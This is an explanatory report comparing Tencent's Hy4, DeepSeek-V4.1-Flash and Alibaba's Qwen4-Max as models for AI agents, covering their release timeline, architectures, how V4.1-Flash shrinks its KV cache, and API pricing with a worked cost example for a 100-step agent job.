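# Hy4, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen4-Max Preview as rival approaches to AI agents

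## The three models, their release dates and the contrast drawn between them

Hy4, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen4-Max are large language models from the Chinese companies Tencent, DeepSeek and Alibaba, respectively. The companies released them between September and November 2026 and offer them mainly for use in agents. An agent is a language model that works toward a goal over many steps, calling tools and reading their results, whereas a simple chatbot writes one reply and waits. Tencent runs the messaging service WeChat and a large games business. DeepSeek is a Hangzhou research company that builds models and sells access to them. Alibaba is a retail and cloud-computing group.

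Commentators usually credit Hy4 with operating a computer well, V4.1-Flash with speed and low running costs, and Qwen4-Max with handling long professional jobs. The companies also differ in whether they let outsiders download their models. How well the commentators' descriptions fit depends on where an agent's time and budget go, which is easiest to see by following one through a job.

### One agent, one short task

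Suppose someone asks an agent to go through a folder of invoices and list the customers who have not paid. The model can only take in text (and, in some models, images) and write text, so it cannot open the folder itself. A separate program, the harness, connects the model to the computer. It gives the model its tools, runs the model's commands and keeps the history of the job.

The harness first sends the model general instructions, a description of each tool and the user's request. The model replies with a tool call, a short structured line that names a tool and what to use it on. Here the first call is for a list of the files in the folder. The harness runs the command, adds the list to the history and sends the whole history back. The next call is to open the first invoice. The harness adds the invoice's text to the history, and the loop repeats. At some point the model might write a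 small program to match invoices against payments, get an error message back and correct the program. Once it has the information it needs, it writes the list of customers without another tool call, and the harness ends the job. *DeepSeek releases V4.1 Flash-1017 with stronger coding and agent capabilities* (TechNode, 2026) described the same loop for software projects, where an agent plans, writes code, calls tools and keeps revising until the result works.

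Models read and write in tokens, units of text that are often part of a word, and providers charge by the token. A model's context window is the most tokens it can take into account at once. Because an agent's history grows with every step, a long job can fill even a large window. One million tokens, the window size now common among these companies' models, is very roughly 750,000 English words.

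The loop has an awkward consequence for cost. Every time the harness calls the model, it sends the earlier text again. If the opening instructions take up S tokens, each step adds a tokens and the job takes n calls, the model receives this much input in total:

nS + a · n(n − 1)/2

With 3,000 tokens of instructions, 1,000 tokens added per step and 20 calls, an agent uses 250,000 input tokens in total, although the last call contains only 22,000. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the part of the total that comes from the added tokens. Providers reduce the computation with a KV cache, which stores intermediate results so that text the model has already processed doesn't have to be recomputed. They bill input that is already in the cache, known as a cache hit, at a lower rate, but that rate still applies to many tokens. DeepSeek (2026) wrote in its announcement of V4.1-Flash that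 cache-hit charges often make up a large share of what agents cost.

Some jobs can't be done with commands alone, because many ordinary programs can only be operated through windows, buttons and menus. An agent needs computer use for these programs. The harness sends the model a picture of the screen, the model returns a click or some keystrokes, and the harness sends a new picture. A model that accepts only text cannot work this way, so the types of input a model accepts matter a lot in this comparison.

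A developer can pay to use a model through an API, the interface through which programs call the model on its provider's servers. If the company has published open weights, the developer can instead download the model and run it on other machines. Open weights are the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, released under a stated licence. All three models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The total number of parameters largely determines how much memory a model needs, while the number used for a given token, called the active parameters, largely determines how much computation that token takes.

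### The order of the releases

Tencent released Hy4 preview first, on 28 August, and published its weights the same day. Tencent (2026) presented it as a model for practical work such as coding. DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash on 10 September. Four days later, it began sending every request for V4-Pro, its older and nominally stronger model, to V4.1-Flash, and said it would do so until a V4.1-Pro was ready. On 17 October, it released a revision of the same model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017. According to TechNode, DeepSeek said the revision finished tasks faster and with shorter output, and improved reasoning, coding, agent work and visual understanding.

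The other two companies released their models in November. Tencent launched the finished Hy4 on 4 November and promised to publish the weights and system cards, documents that describe a model and its testing, "in the coming days" (Tencent, 2026). Alibaba released Qwen4-Max Preview on 11 November and followed it with the general release on 16 November, as TechNode reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026). TechNode also reported the launch of Hy4 flash, a smaller and cheaper relative of Hy4, on 16 November, and reported on 19 November that Tencent had published its weights. Tencent released the weights of the full-size Hy4 on 20 November, 16 days after the model's launch.

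Hy4 and Qwen4-Max Preview came out a week apart in November, but V4.1-Flash was already 55 days old when Tencent launched Hy4, and even its 1017 revision was 18 days old. The claim sometimes made that all three appeared within two weeks of one another is therefore wrong. The gap matters because each company compared its model with the rivals available at the time, so the companies' own charts show different competitors. The September reports compared V4.1-Flash with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. By mid-November, Alibaba was comparing Qwen4-Max with GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1.

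On 2 November, Ma Ju-young (마주영, 2026) reported in *클로드 잡으러 왔다* ("Here to catch Claude"), an article for the Korean outlet AI Post, that DeepSeek had a design for a "super agent" built from a router and workers, in which one agent hands out jobs and others carry them out. The stated aim was to relieve the bottleneck created by the human supervisor's limited attention. The design is a way of organising agents around a model, not a successor to V4.1-Flash. Two weeks later, TechNode reported that users of DeepSeek's chat service were running into limits, which the service blamed on a shortage of capacity.

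There had been a cluster of releases in the summer, from a partly different group of companies that did not include Tencent. An Gwang-seop (안광섭, 2026), an adjunct professor at Sejong University, described it in a ZDNet Korea column, *벤치마크 점수 3점에 30배 비용 내야하나* ("Should three benchmark points cost thirty times as much?"). In three weeks from mid-July, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and then its weights, DeepSeek updated V4 Flash on 31 July, and Alibaba announced a Qwen model with 2.4 trillion parameters on 3 August.

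### What the companies disclosed

The table compares the models. It lists Qwen4-Max Preview separately from the generally released Qwen4-Max because Alibaba released the model in two stages, and the reports on the two stages contain different information.

| Model | Release (2026) | Total parameters | Active parameters per token | Context window | Input | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 preview | 28 August | 770 billion | 49 billion | over 1 million tokens | text | open weights |
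| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 10 September, revised 17 October | 552 billion | 8 billion for input, 16 billion for output | no figure in the announcement | text and visual input | API and open weights |
| Hy4 | 4 November | 770 billion | 49 billion | about 1 million tokens | text, images, video | open weights since 20 November |
| Qwen4-Max Preview | 11 November | not reported | not reported | up to 1 million tokens | text, images, video | limited preview |
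| Qwen4-Max | 16 November | 2.4 trillion, plus 328 billion in a lookup table | 71 billion | up to 1 million tokens | text, images, video | API and Alibaba's own products, no weights |

The finished Hy4 keeps the August preview's parameter counts of 770 billion and 49 billion, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026). These figures are for the language backbone, the part of the model that handles text, so the complete model is somewhat larger if the components that process pictures are extra. Tencent says the new version is better than the preview at following instructions, understanding long contexts, extended tasks and research. Since the backbone did not grow, any such gains most plausibly come from further training rather than added parameters. Hy4 also adds images and video to the preview's text capabilities, along with workflows that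 mix graphical programs and command-line tools.

V4.1-Flash has two figures for active parameters because DeepSeek built it with a lighter part for reading and a heavier one for writing. The name "Flash" can mislead. DeepSeek calls it the smallest model in its new family, but it has 552 billion parameters, more than two thirds as many as Hy4. It does less work per token, using about 1.4 percent of its parameters for each token it reads and 2.9 percent for each one it writes, against 6.4 percent for Hy4. DeepSeek gave no context window for it in the September announcement, though the company had advertised one million tokens for the earlier V4 generation.

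The table also compares models of different rank. Hy4 and Qwen4-Max are their companies' flagships, while V4.1-Flash is officially the bottom of a range whose upper model, V4.1-Pro, DeepSeek had not yet launched in September. Hy4 flash might be a fairer comparison in size and purpose. But DeepSeek treated V4.1-Flash as good enough to take over all of V4-Pro's traffic and said it had better benchmark results than that flagship. V4.1-Flash was doing a flagship's job for the time being, so it is reasonable to compare it with Hy4 and Qwen4-Max as long as readers keep the difference in rank in mind.

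The date of a claim about Qwen4-Max matters. *Alibaba opens Qwen4-Max preview with a million-token context window* (TechNode, 2026) reported that the preview accepted images and video, had a context window of up to a million tokens, and was open to subscribers to Alibaba's Token Plan and to users of the Qwen app and three other Alibaba products. It gave no parameter counts. Those came with the general release five days later, on 16 November, along with a description of the architecture and a set of benchmark results. Neither of TechNode's reports says whether the model changed in between, so results for the general release may not apply to the preview.

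The most detailed account of what Alibaba disclosed on 16 November is PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a summary that Park Jung-hwan wrote for a Korean developers' forum. Qwen4-Max has a 2.4-trillion-parameter backbone, the same size as that of its predecessor, Qwen3.8-Max, which Alibaba released in August. Its active parameters have fallen from 95 billion to 71 billion, which is still about nine times as many as V4.1-Flash uses per input token and more than four times as many as it uses per output token.

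Alibaba changed three parts of the design. One is attention, which relates each token to the text before it and whose computation grows fastest as the history gets longer. Three of every four layers use Gated DeltaNet, which compresses everything read so far into a state of fixed size. The fourth uses what Alibaba calls Qwen Sparse Attention, in which a light indexing component picks out blocks of earlier text that look relevant and the layer attends only to those. Qwen3.8-Max already had the three-to-one pattern, so the sparse layer is the new element. It should reduce the computation needed for each further step when an agent has a long history. DeepSeek has been working on the same problem with different methods.

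Another change widens the residual path, the channel that carries information from layer to layer, into four parallel branches, with gates that control what each layer reads from them and writes back. The last change is the lookup table, in which the model looks up short sequences of tokens at the second layer. It adds what it finds to its representation of the text, which gives it more capacity for very little extra computation. Alibaba calls these additions N-gram embeddings. They account for the 328 billion parameters outside the backbone and bring the model's total to about 2.7 trillion. Park observed that the widened path resembles earlier work on hyper-connections and that the lookup table resembles Engram, a DeepSeek method. Alibaba cited neither and published no equations, so Park left open whether the methods are the same.

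Alibaba's evidence that the redesign works comes from its own tests. It compared the base models, before any training for tasks, by how many bits they need on average to predict one byte of text, where fewer is better. Qwen4-Max needed about 5 to 13 percent fewer bits than Qwen3.8-Max in each of four areas (general knowledge, code, question answering, and science and mathematics) despite using a quarter fewer active parameters. Its results against other companies' models are more mixed. Qwen4-Max came first in four of the 16 benchmarks that Alibaba published, and Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or Kimi K3.1 led in the other twelve. Alibaba chose which benchmarks to publish and still included those twelve, so the table probably doesn't badly exaggerate how well its model performs.

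### How commentators tell the companies apart

Most commentators write about one of these models at a time, and the three-way contrast comes from combining their judgements. Some of their claims are much easier to check than others.

Tencent's main theme is computer use. *Tencent releases Hy4, a powerful frontier AI model introducing visual understanding* (Dotson, 2026), published by SiliconANGLE on launch day, presented visual understanding and computer use as the model's additions. That claim leaves out how well Hy4 uses a computer. V4.1-Flash and Qwen4-Max also accept visual input, so the ability to see a screen does not distinguish Hy4 from them. If Hy4 has an advantage, it should complete a higher share of tasks in real programs.

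Li Na's hands-on test *姚顺雨带队近一年，腾讯混元追上来了吗* (2026), published on 1 December by the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网), also includes a speed result for Hy4. The question in its title is whether Tencent's model team has caught up after almost a year under the researcher Yao Shunyu. In one task, which involved a 3D engine, Hy4 finished 28 minutes sooner than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The margin is large, but it comes from one task against one opponent, and the comparison includes no DeepSeek or Alibaba model. The time an agent takes depends on how fast the model writes, how much it writes, how many steps it chooses to take and how long its tools run, and a single finishing time doesn't show how much each contributed.

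The usual case for DeepSeek is that V4.1-Flash performs well with little computation. Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Ships V4.1-Flash, Enflame Goes Public, and Anthropic's New Accusation*, a weekly digest of Chinese AI news, stressed its low number of active parameters and reported that it narrowly beat GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work in a command-line terminal. Peng called it a new flagship, whereas DeepSeek described it as its smallest new model. Ma saw the company as following a commercial strategy in which, with about 100 billion yuan of new funding, it could press Anthropic and OpenAI on value for money while building a harness that looks for bugs to fix. Whether V4.1-Flash is cheap depends on the total cost of a finished task, since needing many more tokens can offset a low price per token.

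In August, before any of the three models was out, An had raised a related question in his title, whether a lead of three points on a benchmark is worth thirty times the cost. The question still applied in the autumn, because the gaps on at least one general ranking were even smaller. SuperCLUE, a Chinese evaluation project, gave Qwen4-Max 61.61 points, Kimi K3.1 Pro 61.46 and Hy4 61.01 in its November round, as 快科技 reported in *千问、腾讯混元与Kimi并列第1 中文大模型最新榜单公布* (2026). SuperCLUE treats differences of less than a point as ties and placed all three first among Chinese models, so its ranking doesn't help a buyer choose between Tencent and Alibaba. However, it measures general ability in Chinese, and two models that tie on it can still differ considerably over a hundred steps of agent work.

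Alibaba emphasises completing long professional jobs efficiently. Park found two main themes in the launch: Qwen4-Max finishes the same work with fewer tokens than its predecessor, and it can use specialist tools over long stretches in fields such as 3D modelling, manufacturing, finance and law. The evidence for the first is a token saving of 24 to 35 percent per task on Work360, Alibaba's own benchmark of office work, while the second rests mainly on demonstrations. Park also noted that Alibaba was being less open than before. It published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max in August, but for Qwen4 it has promised only smaller open models, without giving sizes or dates.

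Reliability is the part of the contrast with the least evidence. Tencent claims that Hy4 improved on extended tasks, but it is comparing the model with its own preview. Alibaba's plugin for Qwen4-Max lets an agent hand over a first version and revise it as the user comments. This helps catch mistakes but does not show that the model makes fewer of them. Showing that one company's agent is more dependable than another's would require giving both the same long tasks several times and counting how often each agent finished.

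Kim Hyun-min (김현민, 2026) doubted that the models are the main thing to compare. In *텐센트·알리바바·바이트댄스, AI 오피스 전면전* ("Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance in all-out AI office war"), published in July in the Korean newspaper ETNews, he argued that the companies are fighting over the entry point to work, the program people open first when they start a task. His example was Tencent's office agent, WorkBuddy, whose website drew 20.97 million visits from PCs in June, up from about 8 million just after its launch in March. The article predates all three models, but DeepSeek's September announcement lends it some support. DeepSeek listed WorkBuddy among the official partners whose products fully supported V4.1-Flash, which means that Tencent's own agent could run on a competitor's model almost eight weeks before Hy4 launched.

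## How DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reduces the cost of rereading context

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so 228,000 of the 250,000 input tokens in the invoice example repeated text the model had already read. A KV cache avoids most of the repeated computation, but the provider has to store the cache, and the model still has to read from it to generate each token. DeepSeek designed V4.1-Flash to process new input with less computation and store old input in less memory.

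### Attention and the KV cache

A language model is a stack of layers, and each token passes through them as a long list of numbers, its representation. In the attention part of a layer, the model computes three further lists from each representation: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to average the values. When the agent is about to write the name of a customer who hasn't paid, tokens from that customer's invoice might get most of the weight. *KVSeal* (2026), a paper on compressing stored context, gives the standard formula:

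output = softmax(qKᵀ/√d) V

Here q is the current token's query, K and V contain the keys and values of the earlier text, and d is the length of a query or key. Softmax turns scores into weights.

An earlier token's key and value don't change when more text follows, so the model can compute them once and keep them in the KV cache. Serving a request then has two stages. During prefill, the model processes the new input and adds its keys and values to the cache. During decode, it writes one token at a time and consults the cache for each one. In an ordinary model, the cache takes up this many bytes:

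M = 2 · L · H · d · T · b

L is the number of layers that keep a growing cache, H is the number of separate sets of keys and values in each of those layers, d is the length of one key or value, T is the number of tokens and b is the number of bytes per stored number. The 2 accounts for storing both keys and values. *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs* (2026) gives L = 8, H = 4 and d = 256 for Qwen3.5-4B, a small, older Alibaba model. At two bytes per number, the cache takes up 32,768 bytes per token, or about 33 GB for one million tokens. The model's four billion parameters take up only about 8 GB at the same precision.

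While the model is writing, the cache has to stay in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast and expensive memory attached to AI chips. The weights take up part of the HBM and users' caches share the rest, so doubling the cache per token halves the number of long conversations a server can handle at once. This also raises the cost per user, because the chips have to load a large model's weights from memory repeatedly, and fewer simultaneous requests share that work.

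In *Looping Deeper Without Growing the KV Cache*, Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a modified V4.1-Flash that repeats 18 of its layers eight times. They replayed recorded agent traffic, with 512 requests at a time, on a server with four Nvidia GB200 chips. When the server kept a separate cache for every repetition, it ran out of space, discarded users' histories and had to recompute them, and the median wait for the first token was 345 seconds. With about a fifth as much cache per token and the same computation per token, the median wait fell to 11.6 seconds.

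### The Causal Encoder–Decoder

Most language models are decoder-only, meaning the same stack of layers reads the input and writes the output. Each layer computes its keys and values from the output of the layer below, so the model can't fill the cache of layer 30 until a token has passed through the first 29 layers. Every input token therefore goes through nearly the whole stack, although only the prediction from the last input token is used.

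V4.1-Flash divides its 40 layers into an encoder and a decoder of 20 layers each. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company's technical report, the inspiration was YOCO, a 2024 design in which the upper half of the layers shares a cache that the lower half produces. When a harness sends back the result of a tool call, V4.1-Flash handles it as follows:

1. The server retrieves the cache for the part of the history that the model has already processed, so only the new tokens need full computation.
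2. The new tokens pass through the 20 encoder layers, which use 8 billion active parameters per token.
3. The model multiplies each token's final encoder representation, H₂₀, by a learned matrix W. The result, C = H₂₀W, is the entry that the decoder will consult later.
4. The last 128 input tokens also pass through the decoder, to prepare its short-range attention.
5. The model writes its reply. Each output token passes through all 40 layers, which use 16 billion active parameters, and the decoder layers consult the stored entries.

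The entries from step 3 are the decoder's only direct source of information about distant text. "Causal" means that each token's representation depends only on the text before it. Encoders in older translation systems processed text in both directions, so adding a sentence at the end would have changed the representation of everything before it. That would make a cache useless for an agent, whose history grows at every step.

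Step 4 is necessary because every layer also has sliding-window attention, which covers only the most recent 128 tokens. In the decoder, these local keys and values come from each layer's own representation, so the encoder can't supply them. Each layer's window depends on the window of the layer below, so computing them all exactly would require running the last 2,560 tokens (20 × 128) through the decoder. DeepSeek runs only the last 128, which gives an approximation.

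This saves a larger share of computation when more new text arrives. In an ordinary 40-layer model, 20,000 new tokens require 800,000 passes through a layer. V4.1-Flash needs 400,000 in the encoder and 2,560 in the decoder, just over half as many. For a tool result of 200 tokens, the ordinary model needs 8,000 passes and V4.1-Flash needs 6,560, a saving of only 18 percent. An agent that opens long files will therefore benefit much more than one that makes many small calls.

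The previous model, V4-Flash, used 13 billion active parameters for every token, whether it was reading or writing. V4.1-Flash uses 38 percent fewer for reading but 23 percent more for writing. The change suits most agents, which read far more than they write, but it is a disadvantage for long answers to short questions.

The design gives up some depth. When an upper layer of an ordinary model attends to distant text, it uses keys and values that have had almost as much processing as the current token. V4.1-Flash's decoder layers instead all use the representation of that text after layer 20. *HySparse2* (2026) describes another model design for agents that makes the same trade, filling the prompt's cache by running only half of the layers.

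### How the cache shrank to 890 bytes per token

The split alone reduces computation but not memory use. *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) explains that in the general form of the design, every decoder layer still stores its own keys and values, so the cache is as large as an ordinary model's. DeepSeek reduced memory use through separate changes to what each layer stores.

All of a layer's attention heads now share one list of 512 numbers as both key and value, which removes the factors 2 and H from the formula. DeepSeek had used this kind of sharing before. The larger change in V4.1-Flash is that most layers reuse an earlier layer's long-range entries instead of storing their own. The encoder also merges every two tokens into one entry. The table shows how many entries remain.

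| Layers | Long-range attention | Layers that store new entries | Entries per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 (encoder) | none, only the last 128 tokens | 0 | 0 |
| 3–20 (encoder) | yes | 3 | 3 × ½ = 1.5 |
| 21–40 (decoder) | yes | 1 | 1 |
| All 40 | | 4 | 2.5 |

If all 38 layers with long-range attention stored their own entries, there would be 29 per token, or 11.6 times as many.

DeepSeek also reduced the precision of the entries from eight bits per number to four. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so each group of 16 numbers shares a scale factor that adjusts those values to the group's range. DeepSeek used rounded entries during the later stages of training so that the model could adapt to them. DeepSeek kept eight bits for the sliding windows, which are more sensitive to rounding.

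*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* puts the long-range cache at 890 bytes per token, and the published layout confirms the figure. Each entry contains 512 four-bit numbers, which take 256 bytes, and their scale factors, which take 32. It also has a short index key for searching, which takes 68 bytes including its own scale factors. That makes 356 bytes per entry, and at 2.5 entries per token the total is 890 bytes. A history of one million tokens therefore needs about 0.89 GB. DeepSeek's first model needed 437 times as much, which would be about 389 GB for the same history. The 890 bytes don't include the sliding windows, which stay the same size as the history grows.

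The saving is smaller if the serving software doesn't support the four-bit format. Leng and colleagues reported 1.6 KB per token when they ran the model in SGLang, a widely used open-source serving program. Storing the main entries in eight bits would account for most of the difference. Even so, their four-chip server could hold 5.11 million tokens of history, enough for 38 simultaneous requests of 128,000 tokens. Without the sharing between layers, the same space would hold about 440,000 tokens, or three such requests.

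Searching even a small cache takes time, so V4.1-Flash uses the index keys to select the 512 entries that seem most relevant to the current token and attends only to those. Most layers reuse an earlier layer's selection. The decoder's first layer searches the whole history and also lists up to 16,384 candidates. Four later layers make a new selection, but they search only that list. DeepSeek calculates that the work needed to generate one token rises by only a quarter as the context grows from 4,000 to one million tokens.

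### Storage between calls

An agent may wait minutes for a program to finish, or overnight for a person to answer. To free HBM during that time, the provider moves the cache to solid-state drives (SSDs), which are slower but much cheaper. DeepSeek keeps long-range entries there for at least 72 hours.

DeepSeek said at launch that V4.1-Flash needs a quarter of the previous generation's HBM for its cache and an eighth of the SSD storage. The HBM saving comes from the smaller entries. The SSD saving is larger because V4.1-Flash also stops writing sliding-window data to the drives and keeps it in a temporary pool in the servers' ordinary memory. In V4, this data took up almost half of the stored cache, although a session only needs it for a few minutes. Moving it nearly halves the storage, and the smaller long-range entries cut what remains to a quarter, which gives roughly an eighth. How much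 customers save depends on what DeepSeek charges for cache hits.

If the temporary data has expired by the time an agent continues, the model rebuilds it by reprocessing the last 128 tokens of the stored history. Long-range attention for these tokens can still use the stored entries for earlier text, but their sliding windows stop at the start of the 128 tokens. The result is again approximate, and the same history can lead to slightly different internal representations depending on where the stored part ended when the agent was interrupted.

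### Training and the cost in quality

DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens, with seven tokens of text alone for every token of mixed text and images. The data also included recordings of computer use. From the beginning of training, the model used sparse attention, which consults only selected entries. Training sequences were 64,000 tokens long at first, and DeepSeek extended them to one million after the model had trained on 34 trillion tokens. The finished model accepts up to one million tokens.

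According to the technical report, V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters in its backbone and another 196 billion in Engram, DeepSeek's counterpart to the lookup table in Qwen4-Max. The total of 748 billion is close to the size of Hy4. Because the text alone determines which table entries the model needs, a server can keep the table in ordinary memory and fetch the needed entries in advance. DeepSeek also trained a small add-on called DSpark, which speeds up writing by drafting five tokens at once for the main model to check.

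All these changes make it hard to tell how much the smaller cache reduces quality. The clearest evidence would be an ablation, a test that compares the model with and without one component, but *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* contains no ablation figures for the cache. DeepSeek describes the loss from four-bit storage as marginal, the loss from the approximate windows as negligible and the performance of the encoder–decoder design as comparable to its baseline. Outsiders have to rely on DeepSeek for these judgements, as they do for the comparisons with V4.

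DeepSeek's benchmark results for the base models, before any training for agent work, give some reason for caution. On LongBench-V2, a test of understanding long texts, V4.1-Flash scored 45.2 percent, against 44.7 for V4-Flash and 51.5 for the larger V4-Pro. V4.1-Flash barely improved on V4-Flash despite having almost twice as many backbone parameters. It improved far more on other tests, such as the coding test HumanEval, where the score rose from 69.5 to 79.4 percent. The cheaper cache may have held back long-context performance, but the training data could also explain the difference, and a single benchmark can't settle it. Still, the result conflicts with DeepSeek's summary that the new base model is fully on par with its predecessors.

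Leng and colleagues ran a controlled comparison outside DeepSeek, though on a very small scale. They trained encoder–decoder models and ordinary models from scratch on the same text, at about 90, 150 and 340 million parameters. The encoder–decoder models kept a sixth as much long-range cache and still predicted ordinary text slightly better. At 150 million parameters, their loss was 0.8716 bits per byte, against 0.8747 for the ordinary model. The encoder–decoder model at that size also had slightly more parameters (155 million against 151 million), which may explain part of its lead.

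Agents need exact recall whenever they have to repeat a file path or an invoice number from much earlier in a job. To test it, the researchers gave the models 1,024 tokens of text followed by an exact copy, which a model can predict well only if it can retrieve the original. The encoder–decoder did worse than the ordinary model by 0.106 bits per byte at 90 million parameters and by 0.014 at 150 million. At 340 million, the differences had shrunk. This trend is encouraging for V4.1-Flash, which is more than 1,600 times larger than the largest of these models. However, the small models saw at most 2,048 tokens and had neither sparse selection nor four-bit storage, so the experiment tests only the encoder–decoder split and the sharing between layers.

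They also found that repeating some of the decoder's layers improved text prediction only 16 to 40 percent as much as repeating some of the encoder's. How well the model processes text before storing it seems to matter more than how much work it does when looking back. The risk in V4.1-Flash's design is that it saves computation on that first pass.

DeepSeek acknowledges that its tests can't cover every case. It says failures could come from selecting the wrong entries or from rebuilding the windows only approximately. It plans more stress tests at the points where the model resumes from a stored cache. An agent does this after every tool call, so even a rare fault there could show up in a job with hundreds of steps.

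### Long contexts in Hy4 and Qwen4-Max

According to its model card, Tencent's August model, Hy4 Preview, uses a version of DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which DeepSeek introduced in its V3.2 generation. An indexer selects 2,048 entries for each token, and some layers reuse another layer's selection. This reduces the work of searching a long history but doesn't shrink the cache, because layers that share a selection still store their own entries.

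The card lists 78 layers and 512 stored numbers per entry, but gives no cache size per token or measured saving. If every layer keeps its own entries, the cache needs about 40,000 numbers per token, compared with 1,280 for V4.1-Flash. At one byte per number, a history of one million tokens would take up about 40 GB, not counting the index keys. DeepSeek's own cache reductions since V3.2 suggest a gap of similar size. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* put V4-Flash's cache at 7 percent of V3.2's for one million tokens, and V4.1-Flash needs about a quarter of that.

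The estimate probably also applies to the finished Hy4, which has the same parameter counts, although Tencent could have changed the attention without changing them. Tencent claims that the finished model understands long contexts better, but better comprehension doesn't show how much storage a long history needs.

Alibaba took a different approach with Qwen4-Max, in which three of every four layers keep only a fixed-size state and only the remaining attention layers need a cache that grows. The older Qwen3.5 has the same three-to-one pattern. In the small Qwen3.5-4B, the growing cache becomes larger than the fixed state at only 768 tokens, according to *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs*. At one million tokens, it is about 1,300 times larger. The attention layers therefore account for almost all of the memory a long agent job needs, and the pattern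 reduces the total to about a quarter of what an all-attention version would use.

Fixed states also complicate reuse between calls. *RedKnot* (2026), a paper on serving long contexts, notes that the reusable history of such a model consists of both the ordinary cache and these states. A state summarises everything up to one point, and a server can't cut it back to an earlier one. If a harness edits or removes something in the middle of the history, the server has to return to a state saved before the edit and recompute everything from there.

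Qwen4-Max's sparse attention doesn't by itself free any memory, because the blocks it skips for one token may be the ones it needs for the next. The three-to-one pattern isn't enough to calculate how many bytes Qwen4-Max stores per token. A buyer would also need the number of layers and the size and precision of each entry to compare it with DeepSeek's 890 bytes.

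## What an agent task costs and how long it takes

Customers of an API don't pay for the memory that a long history takes up. They pay for tokens, at three different rates. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* gives the billing rule as the number of tokens times the price, so for a whole job the cost is:

cost = p_c · C + p_n · N + p_o · O

C is the number of input tokens that the provider finds in its cache, N is the number of new input tokens, O is the number of output tokens, and each p is the price of that kind of token. Each count is a total over all the steps, so the tokens in an invoice line that stays in the history for 50 more steps count once in N and 50 times in C. O includes the reasoning a model writes before its answer, even when the user never sees it.

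### Prices in autumn 2026

The table gives standard prices in US dollars per million tokens.

| Model | Cached input | New input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, off-peak | $0.003 | $0.15 | $0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, peak | $0.006 | $0.30 | $1.20 |
| Hy4 | $0.042 | $0.834 | $2.501 |
| Hy4 flash | $0.003 | $0.070 | $0.281 |
| Qwen4-Max | about $0.15 (estimate) | $1.50 | $4.50 |

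The DeepSeek prices come from Franzen (2026), *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, which reported them at launch. Peak hours run from 01:00 to 04:00 and from 06:00 to 10:00 UTC, Monday to Friday, or 35 of the week's 168 hours. They cover the morning and afternoon of a working day in Beijing, but a company in New York can work a normal day entirely at off-peak rates.

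DeepSeek's off-peak prices for V4.1-Flash are lower than those for the older V4-Flash by 57 percent for cached input, 32 percent for new input and 9 percent for output. These cuts fit the design of V4.1-Flash, which stores less and uses less computation to read input but uses more active parameters to write output. Former V4-Pro customers got a larger price cut. According to The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*, DeepSeek bills requests redirected from V4-Pro at the Flash rates, which are less than a third of V4-Pro's for output.

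For the August preview of Hy4, Tencent charged 6 yuan per million tokens of new input, 18 for output and 0.3 for cached input. The finished model seems to have the same list prices. EconoTimes' *Hy4 Flash Runs an Automated Task for 0.038 Yuan, Tencent Says* (2026) gave Hy4 flash's rates both in yuan and as percentages of Hy4's, and dividing the yuan rates by the percentages gives 6, 18 and 0.3. In mid-November, Tencent was also offering a temporary 50 percent discount on Hy4. The table's dollar prices for Hy4 are those Samiadjie's *Tencent Hy4 pricing* (2026) listed for the preview, and those for Hy4 flash come from Telecompaper's *Tencent launches Hy4 flash AI model with lower inference costs*.

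Qwen4-Max costs $1.50 for new input and $4.50 for output, according to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026). Alibaba Cloud's *Model inference pricing* lists 10 and 30 yuan in Beijing, down from 12 and 36 for Qwen3.8-Max. The same rate applies to requests of any length up to a million tokens. This matters for agents because some of Alibaba's cheaper models have higher rates for long requests. The input price of Qwen3.7-Plus, for instance, triples once a request exceeds 256,000 tokens. The cached rate for Qwen4-Max is an estimate based on Alibaba Cloud's general example, in which a cache hit costs 10 percent of the input price. The actual rate could be lower.

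Alibaba offered Qwen4-Max Preview to Token Plan subscribers, who pay in credits, with a separate, temporary discount that reduced the credits each call used. On 27 November, Kowalski (2026) reported in *Alibaba retires Qwen4-Max-Preview and switches the old ID to standard pricing* that calls to the preview's old name still worked but were now charged at the standard rate. A subscriber's credit use in mid-November is therefore a poor guide to what the same job costs now.

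### The cost of a job with 100 steps

Suppose an agent takes 100 steps. At each step it rereads 100,000 tokens from the cache, receives 2,000 new ones and writes 1,000. Over the whole task, it reads 10 million cached tokens and 200,000 new ones and writes 100,000, or about 102 input tokens for every output token. That ratio is realistic. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran its benchmarks on MiniMax-M4, a model from another Chinese company, the model read about 97 tokens for each one it wrote.

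| Model | Cached input | New input | Output | Total | Total with no caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, off-peak | $0.03 | $0.03 | $0.06 | $0.12 | $1.59 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, peak | $0.06 | $0.06 | $0.12 | $0.24 | $3.18 |
| Hy4 | $0.42 | $0.17 | $0.25 | $0.84 | $8.76 |
| Qwen4-Max | $1.50 | $0.30 | $0.45 | $2.25 | $15.75 |

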